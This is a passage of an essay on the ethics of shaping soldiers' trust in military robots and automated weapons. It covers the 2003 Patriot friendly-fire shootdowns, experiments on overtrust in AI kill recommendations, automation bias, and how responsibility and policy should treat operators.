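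The label "trust engineers" also covers very different work. One of González's main examples is Jessie Chen's research on the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robotic mule. González describes a small ground robot that communicated with infantrymen, and presents the research as a way to overcome people's lack of trust. But the first published experiment used students, not infantrymen, and Chen and colleagues had not expected transparency to always raise trust. Their display does better on the four questions than any other method here.

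Other projects fit the criticism more closely. In *Trusting Robocop*, which González also describes, Air Force scientists showed people a video of a guard robot using a Taser on someone, and left it unclear whether the robot or the people in the video were at fault. Women reported more trust in the robot than men did. This finding is harmless in itself, but combined with the Air Force's research on personality and trust, such results could help a trainer identify which soldiers are easiest to persuade. It would be useful to tailor a briefing to what each soldier misunderstands, but tailoring it to soldiers' weaknesses would be an efficient way to manipulate them.

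González quotes an Air Force chief scientist's view that good "etiquette" in a machine, such as not interrupting a busy person, can improve performance regardless of the machine's reliability. This is a fair argument for design features that give soldiers no evidence of a robot's reliability. A robot that waits until a soldier has finished firing before it reports on its battery is easier to work with. The soldier makes a mistake only if they treat the robot's good timing as evidence that it aims accurately.

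González also worries that soldiers might humanise robots while they dehumanise people. Soldiers have done both, but one may not encourage the other. The funeral for Boomer does not show that the mourners thought less of anyone else.

### The case for shaping trust

Defenders of the research first argue that doing nothing is dangerous, because undertrust also kills. F-16 pilots, for example, at first resisted Auto-GCAS, which later saved several of them. Suppose soldiers leave a bomb-disposal robot in the truck and walk up to suspected bombs themselves, with a 1% chance each time that one of them dies. Over 100 such approaches, the chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the robot could have done the job, a commander who refused on principle to influence the soldiers' trust would bear some responsibility for any deaths.

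This is a good argument for changing soldiers' minds, but it leaves open how to do it. With Auto-GCAS, the Air Force could simply show pilots the record of rescues. Manipulation becomes tempting when honest evidence fails to persuade soldiers, but that failure is also a reason to check whether the evidence is as good as the trainer thinks.

A second defence is that armies already condition soldiers for their own protection. Recruits practise putting on a gas mask until they can do it in seconds. Few people would call this manipulation, although its purpose is to make them act without thinking.

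Gas-mask drills still do well on the four questions. The alarm is evidence of gas, the recruits know what the drill is for, and nearly all of them would choose it. A false alarm also does little harm, because a soldier who puts on a mask for nothing loses only a minute. Firing in response to a robot's false alert may kill someone, so the comparison supports drilling soldiers to take cover when a robot warns them, but not drilling them to shoot.

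Most programmes also say they want calibrated trust, not simply more trust. CSET's *Building Trust in Human Machine Teams* argues that safe and ethical use of military AI will depend largely on soldiers having "the proper degree of trust". *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer 2023), written at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, also calls for appropriate levels of trust, which vary with the situation. If these programmes do what they say, they protect soldiers from trusting machines too much or too little, which is also what many of their critics want.

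Researchers' stated aims are easy to check against what they measure. Rivers and colleagues set out to "optimize" trust and reliance, but they looked for increases in both. The MIT experiment is one of the few in which researchers deliberately lowered trust. People running a programme to calibrate trust should be able to name a robot that their soldiers learned to trust less.

Sponsors also have reasons to want soldiers to trust robots more. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) lists three groups whose trust defence forces are thought to need: their own personnel, the public, and allies. Soldiers who willingly use a robot help to reassure the public and allies. A force that has already bought thousands of robots would also be embarrassed to discover that its soldiers were right not to use them.

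Soldiers' distrust can also be useful to the force. González quotes Greg Smith, a US Navy commander, on the early years of sharing airspace with drones, when operators sometimes lost contact with their aircraft and brought them dangerously close to crewed ones. In 2010 a task force commander grounded his crewed aircraft at a remote base until he was assured that the control tower and the drone operators, halfway around the world, would follow procedures better. A course that made the aircrews more comfortable around drones might have kept them flying and removed the pressure to fix the procedures.

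## Who is harmed when trust is misplaced

A soldier who trusts a robot too much may be hurt, but other people often bear more of the risk, such as a pilot flying back to base or a family living near a target. They never chose to trust the machine and cannot override it.

Civilians can also die when a crew trusts a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Other researchers also blame the design of the ship's software.

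### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's ground-based Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where its radar also picks up friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's study of why its crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

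The first was a British Tornado, returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards it. The crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator.

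The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. These criteria were so broad that the Tornado matched them as it descended towards its base. The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

The crew's IFF check was weaker than it seemed because the computer had already counted the missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile. The missing reply therefore appeared to confirm a classification that it had helped to produce.

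Other checks were missing. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

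Accounts differ on what the crew did. The ethicist Heather Roff, quoted in Scientific American, described a Patriot prompt as "if you take no action I will fire" and said the operators did not intervene in time. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile themselves, acting on a wrong cue.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that it could not fire. On 2 April this safeguard failed, in steps that Hawley describes:

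1. Radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a shot.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten. The first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot died.

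Konaev and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the system mistook the F/A-18 itself for a ballistic missile. In both, the director gave an order as a precaution, but it had the effect of an order to fire.

### How a rare error became a common one

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the war. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The Defense Science Board (2005) put the number of coalition flights at 41,000. The rate of mistakes therefore depends heavily on what one counts:

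- 2 ÷ 41,000 flights = about 1 in 20,500
- 2 ÷ 11 engagements = about 18%.

Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, so even a very rare error could account for nearly a fifth of the engagements. Many flights may never have come near a Patriot battery, so the error rate among aircraft the system tracked was probably higher than 1 in 20,500. As with the "90% accurate" detector, a crew could overtrust the system's alerts even though the system hardly ever fired on friendly aircraft.

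The crews' trust also protected people. The board judged that eight of the nine missile interceptions succeeded and that the ninth probably did. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask. The order effectively took Patriot out of the war, and luckily no more missiles came. If they had, the loss of trust in Patriot would have harmed the troops on the ground.

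### What investigators blamed

US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Defense Science Board identified three broader problems. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust its software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to skies with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

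Hawley's 2007 report traces the operators' trust back to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions, and its training rewarded them for completing routine drills.

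Hawley had warned about these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the shootdowns, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Through ordinary training and a good war record, the Army had led soldiers to trust Patriot too much, even though the machine had no face or friendly voice.

By 2017 the Army had added oversight of firing decisions and was teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote that training was not much longer and that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially in situations operators had not practised.

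### Simulated decisions to kill

The Patriot crews used a machine that had intercepted real missiles. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would defer to a robot whose advice was worthless.

Participants controlled an armed drone in a simulation with 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

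The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. It actually could not process the pictures, and it disagreed with them half the time, regardless of who was right. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
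| Changed their decision on whether to kill when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people who had heard the robot disagree did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Changing one's mind after a disagreement can be sensible. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. If they disagree, the chance that the participant is right should be

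(0.72 × 0.20) ÷ (0.72 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.80) = 0.144 ÷ 0.368, or about 39%.

Someone with that belief should switch answers. But if the robot's answers are random, its disagreement provides no information, and the participant's first answer still has a 72% chance of being right.

The participants' mistake was therefore to believe that the robot was good at the task. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, with no evidence that it was better. They would have struggled to tell from its answers that it was choosing at random, because a robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with this participant at four or five of the 12 destinations, and the random robot disagreed at six.

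Participants were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. This reluctance partly protects civilians from a faulty adviser, but many participants still switched from civilian to enemy.

Making the robot more humanlike had only a modest effect. In the second experiment, people changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with an expressive humanoid, 68.9% with a box-like machine that talked the same way, and 65.1% with a machine that answered in text. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the humanoid was in the room or on a screen. Removing a robot's face would therefore do little to solve this problem.

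Holbrook and colleagues did not test soldiers, and their task did not resemble how armed forces identify targets. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft gave in to wrong advice much less often, although their task was different and may have been easier. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Asking for a first answer is not enough, because their participants had committed to one before the robot spoke.

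### Who is most prone to automation bias

Automation bias is undue deference to a machine's output. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested who is most prone to it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an algorithm. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little and levelled off among those with the most.

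Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short introduction to AI might therefore leave some soldiers more likely to defer to it. The experiment did not test this directly, because it compared people with different backgrounds and did not teach anyone about AI.

Long experience with a reliable machine can make people less watchful. Konaev and colleagues report that in the simulator test with the false engine-fire alert, the more experienced pilots were less likely to detect automation failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has used one good machine for years may know less about how AI fails than someone who has studied it.

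A more reliable machine may save fewer lives than its error rate suggests, because operators may check it less carefully. Suppose a targeting aid is wrong in 10% of cases and its operators catch half the errors, so that 5% get through. Engineers then cut the error rate to 2%, but the operators relax and catch only one error in ten, so 1.8% get through. The aid makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that reach people on the ground falls by only 64%.

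### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. The case involved targeting software, not a robot, and it is still unclear how far misplaced trust was to blame. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Bloomberg reported that the Maven targeting system had recommended the site (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Palantir, which makes the software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026),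 but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. The cause matters because an officer who trusted an old intelligence file could have approved the same target without AI.

### Responsibility when an institution engineered the trust

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It decided there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and accused the board of hindsight bias. In his view, both Patriot crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

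We usually blame people for a mistake only if they could have known better and acted differently. Training a crew to trust a machine without question makes it harder for them to know better, and a one-minute deadline makes it harder for them to act differently. Other people had more time, and some had more information.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The crew that shot down the Tornado | The display indicated a missile, and there was no IFF reply | Waited a little longer |
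| The tactical director | There was a missile track, but perhaps not that readying a launcher would fire it | Checked the mode or aborted the interceptor |
| Commanders | The system had already shot down one friendly aircraft | Made sure everyone knew how standby and automatic mode worked together |
| Developers | Tests had shown classification errors | Fixed the software or made sure crews knew |
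| Trainers | It is unclear how much they heard about the tests | Included false alarms in practice |

On this view, much of the blame shifts from the operators to the people who shaped their trust. An army cannot reasonably punish an operator for trusting a system that it taught crews to trust without question. Hawley's 2007 report similarly warns against blaming the operators too much, and names software engineers, trainers and commanders among those whose decisions led to the shootdowns.

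Soldiers who follow a machine remain responsible for acting on evidence they can see and have time to use. A soldier who knows that a detector fails in mud, sees mud on the lens and still fires on its alert deserves more blame than one whose instructors hid the fault. A soldier whom the army had secretly conditioned to trust the detector would deserve less blame than either.

When many people contribute to a harm, each can be fully responsible for what he or she knew and failed to do. Developers can point out that commanders chose when to use automatic mode, and commanders can reply that they relied on the developers, but blaming one group need not reduce the other's blame. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI make humans responsible for its use and outcomes, as Konaev and colleagues note. These principles rule out blaming the machine but do not determine which human to blame.

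Blame can also encourage operators to defer to a system. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the results were the same. An operator who lets an automatic system fire may therefore expect less blame than one who stops it and turns out to be wrong. To change that, commanders would have to defend operators who had good reason to override the system, even when the system was right.

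Punishing one operator does not change how the next crew is trained. But if an inquiry blames nobody, the families of the dead may get neither an explanation nor an assurance that anything will change. An armed force can compensate them, publish what went wrong and retrain its crews without first proving that anyone was negligent.

### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the circumstances, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand and for training in what a weapon can and cannot do.

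A general requirement may achieve little, as Patriot's history shows. Hawley writes that air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a similar rule of "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In practice, officials would accept little more than "a warm body" at the controls as meeting the requirement. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The directive also largely leaves out software that only recommends targets to staff, because it governs weapons.

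The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI aims for AI that is both trusted and trustworthy. It makes "warfighter trust" one of six tenets, to be achieved through training and through testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback. CaTE's guidebook offers methods for such testing.

Researchers still treated the directive as current in 2026. In May, Kahn and colleagues cited it as national policy on human oversight of force. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) call its definition of an autonomous weapon the most commonly cited one. They also list the United States among governments with responsible-AI policies, but this is weak evidence of how closely the Pentagon still follows the 2022 plan. The Pentagon can revise either document without a vote in Congress.

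International texts address automation bias by name. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges them to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". In May 2025, a UN group of experts on autonomous weapons included a similar measure in a provisional text. These provisions address excessive trust in machines, so they would not have covered the *Vincennes* crew's rejection of a correct identification.

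Hepworth and colleagues want to replace a popular standard, "meaningful human control", with "meaningful human command". They argue that control implies a machine with little autonomy and a person who directs each of its actions. Their alternative draws on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to decide how to carry it out. In the Australian military doctrine they use, command includes responsibility and accountability, so a commander who delegated a task to a robot could not delegate these with it.

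Mission command also depends on subordinates understanding what the commander wants, and Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines meet some of its principles only in certain contexts. In the F/A-18 case, a human launcher crew that heard "Bring your launchers to ready" could have prepared to fire and waited for the next order. The automatic system could not represent what the director intended, and it fired as soon as a launcher was ready.
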